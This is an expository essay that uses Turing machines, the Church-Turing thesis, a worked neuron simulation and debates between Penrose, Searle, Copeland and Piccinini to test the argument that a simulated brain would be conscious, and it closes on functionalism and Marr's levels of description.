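# The computability of mind and arguments against machine consciousness

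## The argument that a simulated brain would be conscious

Machine consciousness is the idea that a computer, or some other thing that people build, could have experiences of its own. One of the main arguments for it goes by way of the brain. A brain is a physical system, and scientists can already write programs that imitate small ones in outline. If a program could imitate everything in a human brain that matters for the mind, then the computer running it would seem to have whatever the brain has, consciousness included. In numbered form:

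1. A Turing machine, which is an idealised computer, can simulate the brain processes that matter for the mind (the simulability claim).
2. Running that simulation is enough for consciousness (the sufficiency claim).
3. So a suitably programmed computer would be conscious.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Anyone who thinks that no computer could ever be conscious must therefore deny at least one premise. Denying the simulability claim means holding that brains do something no computer can compute, which would be surprising. The sufficiency claim can be denied without disputing anything about brains or physics, by holding that even a perfect simulation would lack something that consciousness requires.

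The words "that simulation" matter because both premises must be about the same simulation. Suppose a program tracks which neurons fire and when, but consciousness depends on the chemistry inside each neuron. Then the first premise is true of one simulation and the second, if it is true at all, is true of a different one, so the conclusion doesn't follow. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by splitting similar reasoning into three claims. The relevant dynamics of the brain must be computable in principle, the simulation must be feasible on hardware that could physically exist, and it must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. The short version above omits the claim about feasible hardware, so its conclusion holds only for an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory.

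Denying a premise blocks the argument, but the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that someone can reject computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, and still allow that digital machines could be conscious, provided their hardware has certain non-computational features. Conversely, a computational functionalist might think that the computation has to be analog, working with continuously varying quantities, and so rule out consciousness in digital computers.

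### Consciousness, functions and Turing machines

In this argument, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Campero and colleagues give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Intelligence is a separate matter, because a program that wins every game of chess it plays may or may not feel anything.

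A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. Sorting, for example, pairs a jumbled list with the same list in order. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function usually has many. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both give the same answers, so you can't tell from the inputs and outputs which one ran. Campero and colleagues note that consciousness might depend on a system's algorithm as well as the function it computes, and that someone who thinks so can still be a computational functionalist.

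Turing (1936) introduced the Turing machine in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelling it on a person calculating on paper. The machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules determines, for each state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, using four states. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first state, moves right without printing in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first state in the fourth.

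Other machines of the same kind do arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes one that adds. By convention, a row of *n* + 1 ones stands for the number *n*, so the tape for 3 + 4 starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, returns to the front and erases another 1. This leaves eight 1s, which stand for 7.

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its value for every input. This definition doesn't limit the resources a machine can use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. But not every function is computable. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (a standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties), whether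 it is provable. The simulability claim could therefore be false. People often support it by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following exact rules with pencil and paper.

Turing also found that a single machine can do the work of all the others. He showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a string of symbols or a single number. His universal machine starts with such a description on its tape and then computes whatever sequence the described machine would have computed. An ordinary computer does the same with its programs, within the limits of its memory, so simulating a brain would require writing a program but not building a special machine. This is why the argument can move from "a Turing machine" in the first premise to "a suitably programmed computer" in the conclusion.

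### Simulating one neuron by hand

In a simulation, one system runs through a series of states that somebody interprets as the states of another system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines external simulation in roughly this way. A climate model simulates a storm because people read some of its variables as pressure and temperature. Similarly, a neural simulation simulates a brain because people read numbers in memory as quantities such as membrane potentials (the voltages across neurons' outer membranes).

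One neuron is enough to see how it goes. A membrane holds electric charge and slowly leaks it, so when no current is coming in, the voltage drifts back to a resting value. A textbook chapter, Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak and arrives at this equation for the case without input:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}})$$

Here *V* is the voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> is its resting value, and τ is a time constant that determines how fast the voltage drifts toward rest. A neuron at −60 millivolts (mV), with a resting value of −70 mV and a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), is 10 mV above rest, so its voltage is falling at 10/20 = 0.5 mV per millisecond. The simulation treats this rate as constant for one millisecond, then recalculates it from the new voltage and repeats the process. The first step gives −60.5 mV. The neuron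 is then 9.5 mV above rest, so the rate drops to 0.475 mV per millisecond and the second step gives −60.975 mV.

The pretence costs some accuracy, since the real rate slackens during the millisecond. For so simple an equation there is an exact solution to compare with, in which the distance from rest shrinks by a factor of e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. After 1 ms it gives −70 + 10 × 0.9512, or about −60.49 mV. Shorter steps come closer:

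| Time | Steps of 1 ms | Steps of 0.1 ms | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −60.000 mV | −60.000 mV | −60.000 mV |
| 1 ms | −60.500 mV | −60.489 mV | −60.488 mV |
| 2 ms | −60.975 mV | −60.954 mV | −60.952 mV |
| 20 ms | −66.415 mV | −66.330 mV | −66.321 mV |

Shortening the steps to a tenth of their length cuts the error to about a tenth, and the only limit on shortening them further is how long the computation takes.

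Researchers simulate whole insect nervous systems with model neurons hardly more complicated than this one. They add a threshold voltage at which the neuron fires. Firing resets the neuron's voltage and raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, wired according to a map of the real fly's connections. Every neuron rests at −52 mV, has a time constant of 20 ms and fires above −45 mV, and the program advances in steps of 0.1 ms. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a model of the fly's complete central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, that runs on a single chip and simulates 100 ms of fly time in about 87 ms.

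This is some evidence for the simulability claim, though less than it may seem. Models of this type have predicted how flies feed in response to tastes, and experiments confirmed the predictions, so the simple equations capture something real. But a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and nobody knows how much of the detail inside each one matters. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, calls one such model of 127,400 fly neurons a genuine whole-brain model and adds that its neurons are highly simplified. Modellers have chosen different levels of detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two earlier attempts on the fly, each covering about 14 to 15% of its neurons. One used similarly simple neurons, and the other modelled the biophysics of the cell in much more detail. The success of a coarse model shows that a computer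 can run it, but leaves open whether it contains the processes that matter for a mind.

A simulation has the same general relation to its target at any level of detail. After the first step above, the computer stores the number −60.5, which represents a voltage. The later numbers follow from it in nearly the same way as the later voltages would follow in the neuron. This also holds for runs that nobody has carried out. If the stored value were changed to −55, the numbers that followed would be close to the voltages of a neuron that really started at −55 mV. But the computer contains no membrane with 60.5 mV across it. The voltages in its circuits encode the digits of the number, and they do not fall towards −70 mV over the next few dozen milliseconds. Someone who does the calculation on paper gets the same numbers, also without producing the voltages they represent.

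The voltage missing from a simulated neuron does not matter for predicting the neuron's behaviour, but it does matter for driving a real muscle, unless added equipment turns the numbers back into currents. The sufficiency claim amounts to saying that the numbers, or at least the pattern of causes and effects that produces them, are enough for consciousness. Kanai and Ma argue that pointing out that a simulated brain is only a simulation is not enough to refute this claim. A critic has to identify a structure that consciousness depends on and that the computer fails to realise. Kanai and Ma also make clear that their argument does not make every simulation conscious.

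### Penrose's four viewpoints

In his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sorted the possible positions into four viewpoints, A to D. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes them in his review of the book, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). Penrose uses the word "awareness" to mean consciousness.

| Viewpoint | Can a computer simulate the brain's action? | Would running the simulation be enough for consciousness? |
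|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | No |
| D | Leaves this open | Leaves this open |

Viewpoint A holds that all thinking is computation and that carrying out the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. It has many defenders, including Fitz (2025), whose *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* starts from the hypothesis that consciousness is a functional property of certain computational systems, whatever their material. Viewpoint B accepts that all thinking is computation but denies that the right computation is enough for consciousness. It holds that consciousness is a feature of the brain's physical action, and that a computer can simulate any physical action, but the simulation by itself is not conscious. The best-known defender of B is the philosopher John Searle.

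Penrose himself holds C, the view that no computer can even properly simulate the physical action that produces consciousness. His argument for it starts from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. He had set out the position earlier in Penrose (1990), where he remarks that a physical process may follow a well-defined mathematical law that is not computable. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose grants that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does, but he attributes consciousness to physics not yet known. C also allows for a conscious artefact, provided it harnesses the same non-computable physics as the brain, though Penrose would not call it a computer.

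According to viewpoint D, no scientific account, physical or computational, can explain consciousness. Chalmers objects that D answers a different question from the other three viewpoints. A, B and C concern what it takes to simulate our physical action and to bring about consciousness, while D concerns only what it takes to explain consciousness. Somebody can therefore hold both A and D, as Chalmers does. He thinks that the right computation would bring about consciousness and that neither physics nor computation alone would explain why. He seems to be right that A and D are compatible, so a person who accepts D still has to decide whether the argument's two premises are true.

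That leaves B and C for anyone who wants to reject the conclusion, and B seems to assume much less. It needs no new physics and no uncomputable processes in the brain, and it fits the common feeling that a simulation of a thing differs from the thing itself. Penrose called Searle's position tenable but not very helpful, because it gives no insight into why some objects that carry out algorithms (brains) should have mental qualities while others (electronic computers) should not. A defender of B can reply that some physical feature of brains makes the difference, but then it is fair to ask which feature, and why a simulation that includes it would still fall short. If the feature matters because of its pattern of causes and effects, and a computer can have that pattern too, B starts to move towards A. If no computer can reproduce what the feature does, B has become C. The question is therefore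 whether someone can grant that a computer could simulate everything in the brain that matters for the mind, and still have good reason to deny that the computer would be conscious.

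## What the Church-Turing thesis says about brains

Viewpoints A and B both hold that a computer could simulate the brain, and the reason people most often give is the Church-Turing thesis. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who arrived at the thesis independently in the mid-1930s, were describing what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. Many philosophers have read it much more broadly, as saying that a Turing machine can imitate any orderly process. But the thesis Turing and Church meant could be true even if no computer could simulate a brain.

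### Computers who were people

In 1936 a computer was a person. Businesses, governments and research institutes employed thousands of clerks to calculate by fixed rules, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised description of their work. Logicians call the kind of procedure that such a clerk follows an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

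1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. It gives the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake.
3. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with no machinery except paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight or ingenuity.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions for an effective method. The Church-Turing thesis is that if an effective method exists for finding a function's values, some Turing machine can compute that function. The converse also holds, because a clerk can work through a Turing machine's table of rules by hand.

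Turing thought that any argument for the thesis must in the end appeal to intuition, since "effective method" is an informal idea. His main argument was that a clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only a finite number of relevant states of mind. A finite table can therefore record what the clerk does in every case, and a machine can follow the table. Church had defined a class of functions by repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same class. Several other definitions turned out to give that class too.

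This agreement is good evidence that the definitions capture effective methods, because that is what their inventors were trying to capture. The computer scientist Allen Newell concluded from it that the same limits apply to every possible mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a fallacy, since a machine might have some basic operation that no clerk could perform. The logician Robin Gandy called the claim about machines Thesis M, and pointed out that it fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws, which set no limit on how fast signals can travel.

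### A function that no Turing machine computes

A counting argument shows that Turing machines can't compute everything. A string of symbols encodes each machine's table of rules, and sorting these strings by length, then alphabetically within each length, puts every Turing machine on a single numbered list. A collection is countable if its members fit on such a list.

Functions don't fit. Take only the functions that give 0 or 1 for each whole number, and suppose that somebody had a complete list of them, starting like this:

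| Function | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*<sub>0</sub> | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *f*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| *f*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| *f*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| *g* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The function *g* in the last row is made by changing every value on the diagonal, so that *g*(*n*) = 1 − *f<sub>n</sub>*(*n*). It differs from *f*<sub>0</sub> at input 0, from *f*<sub>1</sub> at input 1 and so on, so it is nowhere on the list. The same method works on any list, so no list is complete. Because there are countably many Turing machines and uncountably many functions, most functions can't be computed by any Turing machine.

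It may look as if a machine could compute *g* after all, at least when the list contains only computable functions. Find the *n*th machine, run it on *n* and change the answer. But some Turing machines run forever without giving an answer, and no machine can weed them all out. The function that would do the weeding is called the halting function:

$$H(p,x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if program } p \text{ eventually stops on input } x\\ 0 & \text{if it runs forever}\end{cases}$$

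Running the program is not enough to find *H*. If the program stops, *H* is 1, but if it is still running after a billion steps, it may stop at the next step or never.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program computes *H*. Suppose that some program does. Then another program, *q*, can use it to take the text of any program *p* and compute *H*(*p*, *p*), which is 1 if *p* stops when given its own text and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer is 1, *q* goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is 0, *q* stops. If *q* stops when given its own text, then *H*(*q*, *q*) is 1, so *q* loops forever. If it loops forever, then *H*(*q*, *q*) is 0, so *q* stops. Both cases are contradictory, so no program computes *H*.

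Books usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu collect eleven such attributions, including one by Penrose and one by Hamkins himself, and show that the halting problem is not in the paper. Turing meant his machines to run forever. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. The logician Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

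One short definition fixes every value of *H*, and each value is either 0 or 1. This matters for the question about brains because it shows that a precise rule can define a function that is not computable.

### Oracle machines and the Church-Turing fallacy

In the doctoral thesis he wrote under Church in 1938, Turing also described machines that could compute such functions. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation, which returns the values of a function that no ordinary Turing machine can compute. Copeland (1998) explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that a program uses this operation by writing the input on the machine's tape, between two markers, and putting the machine into a special state. A component that Turing called the oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, depending on whether the answer is 1 or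 0, and the program continues. Turing didn't explain what might be inside the oracle, just as he hadn't explained in 1936 how to build the parts of an ordinary Turing machine, because it made no difference for his mathematical purposes.

If the oracle returns the halting function, the machine can decide whether a statement of first-order logic is provable, which no ordinary Turing machine can do. It writes a program that goes through all proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof of the statement. Then it calls the oracle on that program. The oracle returns 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it isn't.

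An oracle machine follows a finite program, one exact step at a time, but its program can include a step that gives the value of the halting function. No Turing machine can compute that function, so no Turing machine can simulate every process that people can describe as a series of exact steps. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't imply otherwise, because it covers only what a clerk could do by rote, and no clerk could carry out the oracle's step that way.

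Copeland finds that inference on both sides of the debate about machine minds. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle thought it could be demonstrated that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He stated Church's thesis as the claim that a computer can simulate anything that has "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps", and said his conclusion followed trivially from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses this passage.

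The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar slip when arguing against Searle in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They first state Church's thesis correctly, as a claim about functions with a rote procedure, but then infer from it and Turing's work that a standard computer with enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The halting function is a counterexample. They later apply the same results to the function behind a conscious person's behaviour, which they describe in brackets as "presumably effective". The reasoning would be valid if that were an explicit premise, but the premise would need its own argument, which neither Church nor Turing had provided.

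Copeland calls this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. It is the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or some theorem that Church or Turing proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. It is an easy mistake to make. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who has written at length against the fallacy, relates in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that in 2006 he found a perfect example of it in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia.

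Copeland objects to an inference, but its conclusion may still be true. Nobody has built an oracle, and the known designs for one are outlandish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment over its first operation, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third and so on. It would complete infinitely many operations in two moments, so it could run any program forever and report whether it ever stopped. There is no sign that neurons do anything like this. But the reasons for thinking neurons work differently come from physics and biology, and the theory of computation can't supply them.

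### The modest and bold physical theses

Some people who cite the Church-Turing thesis probably mean a claim about physical systems. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) distinguishes modest and bold versions of this claim and asks whether either could show that the mind is computation, meaning that computations in the brain explain mental capacities such as memory and reasoning.

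The modest thesis is that any function a physical system computes is Turing-computable. It is true if and only if it is physically impossible to build a machine that computes more than a Turing machine can. Piccinini thinks the thesis is quite plausible for any device that people might construct, and sees little reason to suppose that brains have access to the exotic physics that known designs for such machines require. But the thesis implies only that if brains compute, the functions they compute are Turing-computable. Showing that brains compute would take a separate argument, as it would for the weather or the solar system.

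The bold thesis holds that any function whose values a physical system generates is Turing-computable, whether or not the system computes. Brains are physical systems, so if the thesis is true, the functions from their inputs to their outputs are Turing-computable too. Piccinini doubts that it is true. Genuinely random processes falsify it, and it is hard even to state for other processes, because physicists describe most systems with quantities that vary continuously, while Turing machines work on strings of separate symbols. Mathematicians have extended the idea of computation to continuous quantities, but under two of the extensions that Piccinini considers, every function from strings to strings counts as computable, including the halting function, so the bold thesis is false when restated in those terms.

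Even if the bold thesis is true, it does little to show that the mind is computation. It would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, and Piccinini gives stomachs as an example of mechanisms that do not compute. People turned to computation because they hoped it would explain what is special about minds. If every physical process counts as computation, calling thought computation explains nothing about thought in particular.

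This objection is weaker against the simulability claim than against the view Piccinini is attacking. The simulability claim requires only that a Turing machine can simulate the relevant brain processes, not that the brain computes or that computation explains anything. Its defenders can accept that a Turing machine can simulate digestion as well. But the stomach example is a problem for the sufficiency claim. A simulated stomach digests no food, so the fact that a computer can simulate an organ is no reason, by itself, to expect the simulation to do what the organ does. Anyone who thinks brains are different in this respect needs a further argument.

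In a later paper, *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini defends the modest thesis with a usability constraint. A physical process counts as computing a function only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values they want. He thinks nobody has shown that any proposed counterexample meets this constraint. The constraint seems sensible for deciding what people can compute, but it is less useful for the question about brains, since a brain process might be uncomputable even if no observer could use it to obtain the values of a particular function. The modest thesis would then be true, but the simulability claim could still be false.

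### Webb's finite states and Dennett's homunculi

If thinking consisted of following an effective method, the original thesis would apply to it directly, with no need for a physical version. Judson Webb argued for something close to this in a 1980 book. He held that a person has only finitely many internal states, can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment, and has a finite stock of basic behaviours. On his account, the present internal state and the state of the environment together determine what the person does and which internal state comes next, so the person is in effect a Turing machine's table of rules.

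Piccinini replies that Webb took his finite numbers from Turing's analysis of the clerk, where they had a special justification. A clerk who is calculating must be able to tell his states apart, or he might confuse two very similar ones and get the calculation wrong. Turing also thought that written instructions could replace the clerk's states of mind, and a finite set of instructions can distinguish only finitely many states. Neither reason applies to a person who isn't calculating. Neuroscientists ordinarily describe neurons with continuous quantities, such as the membrane voltage in the earlier example, which passes through infinitely many values as it falls.

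The brain may still have only finitely many states that make any difference, in which case the simulability claim is easy to satisfy. Copeland accepts in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that a Turing machine can simulate any machine with a bounded, finite number of separate states, using a table that lists everything the machine could do. He adds that the only way to fill in the table might be to run the original machine and record what happens. Simulability in principle requires only that the table exist, so this is no objection to it. But relying on such a table creates a difficulty for the argument as a whole, because both premises must be about the same simulation. A computer that looks up a brain's responses in an enormous table may have very little of the brain's internal organisation, and a functionalist who thinks that this organisation matters would have no reason to call the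 computer conscious.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that a psychological theory cannot explain intelligence by means of an intelligent part inside the head, which philosophers call a homunculus (a little man), because that part would itself need explaining. A good theory should therefore break the mind down into parts that need no intelligence to do their work. Dennett concluded that these parts must perform tasks that "any fool can do", and that these are exactly the tasks the Church-Turing thesis covers.

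Piccinini agrees that this works for theories that explain behaviour by procedures, such as a program for doing mental arithmetic. But psychologists can also explain an ability by describing the parts of a mechanism and how they are arranged, and a mechanism need not follow a procedure. Neither kind of theory may appeal to homunculi, but the Church-Turing thesis is relevant only to theories that involve procedures.

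Copeland has a different answer, which applies even if the theory does consist of procedures. He imagines a device that stores a continuously variable quantity called charge. When two charges flow in, it outputs their sum. The device adds real numbers, including numbers whose digits no Turing machine can produce, so what it computes is not Turing-computable. Yet it is only a container for charge and has no intelligence. The example depends on idealised physics with unlimited precision, but Dennett's argument was supposed to hold whatever the physics. Dennett seems to have wrongly assumed that a clerk can do any task that needs no intelligence.

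### How exact a simulation has to be

When a universal Turing machine simulates another Turing machine, it reproduces the other machine's symbols exactly. A weather program approximates the real weather for a while. People call both "simulation", but Piccinini points out that the Church-Turing thesis is relevant only to the exact kind. Whether a computer can approximate a brain depends instead on the equations that describe the brain and the methods for solving them.

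The simulated neuron described earlier was an approximation. Such a simulation stays within an error bound ε, up to some time *T*, if

$$|V_{\text{sim}}(t)-V(t)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every calculated time } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T.$$

A single program can simulate that neuron to within any error bound ε above zero, because it can take ε as an input and choose a small enough step size. For most purposes this is as good as an exact simulation, though the computer never stores all the digits of the true voltage.

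A Turing machine can't reliably approximate every continuous system. Copeland describes an imaginary machine that receives two continuous quantities and prints 1 if they are exactly equal and 0 if they are not. Suppose a Turing machine gets the first thousand digits of each quantity and they all match. The quantities may still differ at the next digit, so the Turing machine can't determine which number to print. Giving it a million digits wouldn't solve the problem. A neuron with a firing threshold poses a milder version. If the true voltage peaks just below the threshold, a tiny rounding error can make the simulated neuron fire when the real one would not.

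Chalmers has argued that because real neurons are noisy, a brain can't reliably depend on detail that the noise drowns out, so a simulation accurate to well below the level of the noise does as well as the brain itself. Copeland objects that this assumes a fixed limit to precision. Precision might always be finite and still have no upper limit, because the noise could sometimes drop lower than it ever had before. There might be a Turing machine that simulates the system at each level of noise, but no general method for finding these machines, in which case no single machine could simulate the system at every level. Copeland is right that Chalmers hasn't proved his point, but Copeland's alternative requires a brain process that exploits ever finer detail whenever the noise drops, and such a process is so far only a possibility.

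The accuracy a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Piccinini observes that if any amount of error is acceptable, a computer can trivially approximate every physical system. Under stricter standards the claim is hard to assess, especially for random or chaotic systems, whose behavior can't be predicted far ahead. For a simulated brain, the errors would have to be too small to disturb whatever consciousness depends on, and nobody yet knows how small that is.

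### Turing's caution and Copeland's five hypotheses

Turing did not think he had proved that a computer could simulate a brain. He discussed the question in his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, fifteen years after the paper that is supposed to have settled it. He argued that a digital computer can take the place of any rival calculating machine, so if brains are machines of the right sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He said this argument rested on assumptions that people could quite reasonably challenge. One was that the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation". He said that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. Another was that the computer would have enough storage, and he guessed that it would need to be at least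 a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. Turing was inclined to believe that somebody would find the program, but he presented this as his opinion.

Copeland sets out five hypotheses about the brain. He takes the first three from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who thought the only alternative to them was that science cannot explain consciousness. Copeland adds the other two.

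| Hypothesis | Is the brain a computing machine? | Could a Turing machine simulate it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A Turing machine can simulate the brain perfectly, but the brain is not a computer | No | Yes |
| 3. No computing machine can simulate all of the brain's cognitive activity | No | No |
| 4. The brain is an oracle machine | Yes | No |
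| 5. An oracle machine can simulate the brain perfectly, but the brain is not an oracle machine | No | No |

Searle accepts hypothesis 2. Penrose accepts a strong form of hypothesis 3, since he thinks his argument from Gödel's theorem applies to oracle machines as well as Turing machines. The hypotheses are about computation, so none of them settles whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

If hypothesis 4 is true, denying the simulability claim is not enough to rule out machine consciousness. No ordinary computer can simulate the brain if it is an oracle machine. But an oracle machine still runs a program, and its description, like a Turing machine's, doesn't specify what it is made of. Copeland concludes that hypothesis 4 would vindicate functionalism. If engineers could build the oracle from something other than neurons, a functionalist would expect the resulting machine to have a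 mind.

Choosing between these hypotheses takes evidence about brains. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that whether a Turing machine can simulate all actual physical systems depends on the laws of physics. Chalmers at least gives the right kind of argument when he says that the laws of physics appear to be computable and that computers should therefore be able to simulate human behaviour. Piccinini objects that Chalmers applies computability too directly to equations with continuous quantities. This is a reason to claim only that a computer could approximate the brain's behaviour, which has a good deal of support. Modellers can solve the standard equations for neurons as accurately as they like, and nobody has identified a process in the brain that a computer couldn't approximate. A single discovery in physics or neuroscience could still overturn this claim. Searle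 can reasonably assume that a computer could simulate the brain, but this does not follow trivially from anything Church or Turing established.

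## Functionalism and the level at which a mind is described

Even if a computer could simulate a brain with any degree of accuracy, a further argument would be needed to show that the computer was conscious. The usual one relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role, rather than its material, makes it the kind of state it is. If pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, and something in the computer plays that role, then the computer is in pain. But functionalists disagree about what the role includes, and on some accounts no simulation could play it.

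### Putnam's machine tables

Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that has two states, A and B. Each time the machine receives a 1, it switches to the other state. It prints "Odd" on leaving A and "Even" on leaving B, so a machine that starts in A keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. A functionalist defines state A like this:

$$x \text{ is in } A \iff \exists P\,\exists Q\,[R(x,P,Q)\ \text{and}\ x \text{ is in } P]$$

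Here *R*(*x*, *P*, *Q*) means that if *x* is in *P*, a 1 makes it print "Odd" and go to *Q*, and if *x* is in *Q*, a 1 makes it print "Even" and go to *P*. Any two states related in this way satisfy the definition, whether the machine is made of gears or transistors. Functionalists want to define pain similarly, as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make a person say "ouch", lose concentration and wonder whether they are ill.

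The philosopher Hilary Putnam worked out a version of functionalism for pain in a 1967 paper, which he republished as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine but has sense organs and muscles in place of a tape. Its table of rules gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. Putnam proposed that every creature capable of pain has a certain kind of table, and that it is in pain exactly when its sensory inputs belong to a certain set. The table would have to include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. These inputs would normally signal damage to the body, and the creature would strongly prefer not to have them.

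Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true, mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens that feel pain would all share one such state, and no creature incapable of pain could have it. The same would have to hold for every other mental state, so the theory is false if, for example, hunger has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such example exists. He also rejected behaviourism, which identifies pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, describes one of Putnam's examples. Two animals have had their motor nerves cut, so both are paralysed and have the same dispositions. If only one still has working sensory nerves, only that one will feel pain when injured.

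### Functionalism without computation

Computation appears in these arguments only in the choice of model. Piccinini points out that Putnam had already proposed functionalism in a 1962 lecture, where he said it was somewhat unlikely that the mind or the brain is a Turing machine. Five years later, Putnam stated the view in terms of automata. Piccinini finds no argument for the change, only Putnam's remark that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. That remark applies to stomachs as much as to brains, as does the bold physical thesis.

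In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini concludes that functionalism and the view that the brain computes are independent. Computational functionalism combines them by holding that the relevant functional roles are computational.

A functionalist can deny the simulability claim, for example by accepting Copeland's hypothesis that the brain is an oracle machine. Even a computational functionalist could accept that hypothesis, as long as an oracle's operations count as computation. Conversely, Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain but rejects functionalism.

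A functionalist can also accept the simulability claim and deny the sufficiency claim. Chandaria and colleagues compare mental states with hearts. Anything that pumps blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. But a computer simulation of a heart pumps no blood, so by this definition it isn't a heart. Some biological functionalists think that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and bodily regulation. They could argue that a simulated pain lacks these effects and so isn't pain. The argument for machine consciousness therefore needs computational functionalism, or something close to it. The octopus example gives no reason to accept such a view, because octopuses also have hormones and bodies to regulate.

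The success of computational explanations in psychology is weak evidence that computation is enough for consciousness. Piccinini argues in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that computation could be an important part of the explanation of memory, reasoning and behaviour even if consciousness requires something more. Some of these explanations already mention conscious states but need another theory to explain why those states are conscious.

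### Marr's levels and two ways to sort a list

A computational functionalist has to specify what counts as the same computation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a system that processes information. His computational level is the function from inputs to outputs, such as putting a list in order. His algorithmic level is the procedure that gets from one to the other, and his implementation level is the physical system that carries the procedure out. Bubble sort and merge sort, introduced earlier, agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level. With the list 4, 2, 3, 1 they go like this:

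| Stage | Bubble sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 2 3 1 | 4 2 3 1 |
| 1 | 2 4 3 1 | 2 4 / 3 1 |
| 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 2 4 / 1 3 |
| 3 | 2 3 1 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 3 4 | |
| 5 | 1 2 3 4 | |

Each stage of the bubble sort is one swap. The merge sort combines its two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The difference in the number of comparisons grows with the length of the list. For 1,000 items in reverse order, bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000. A laptop or a person with index cards could carry out either procedure, which would be a difference at the implementation level.

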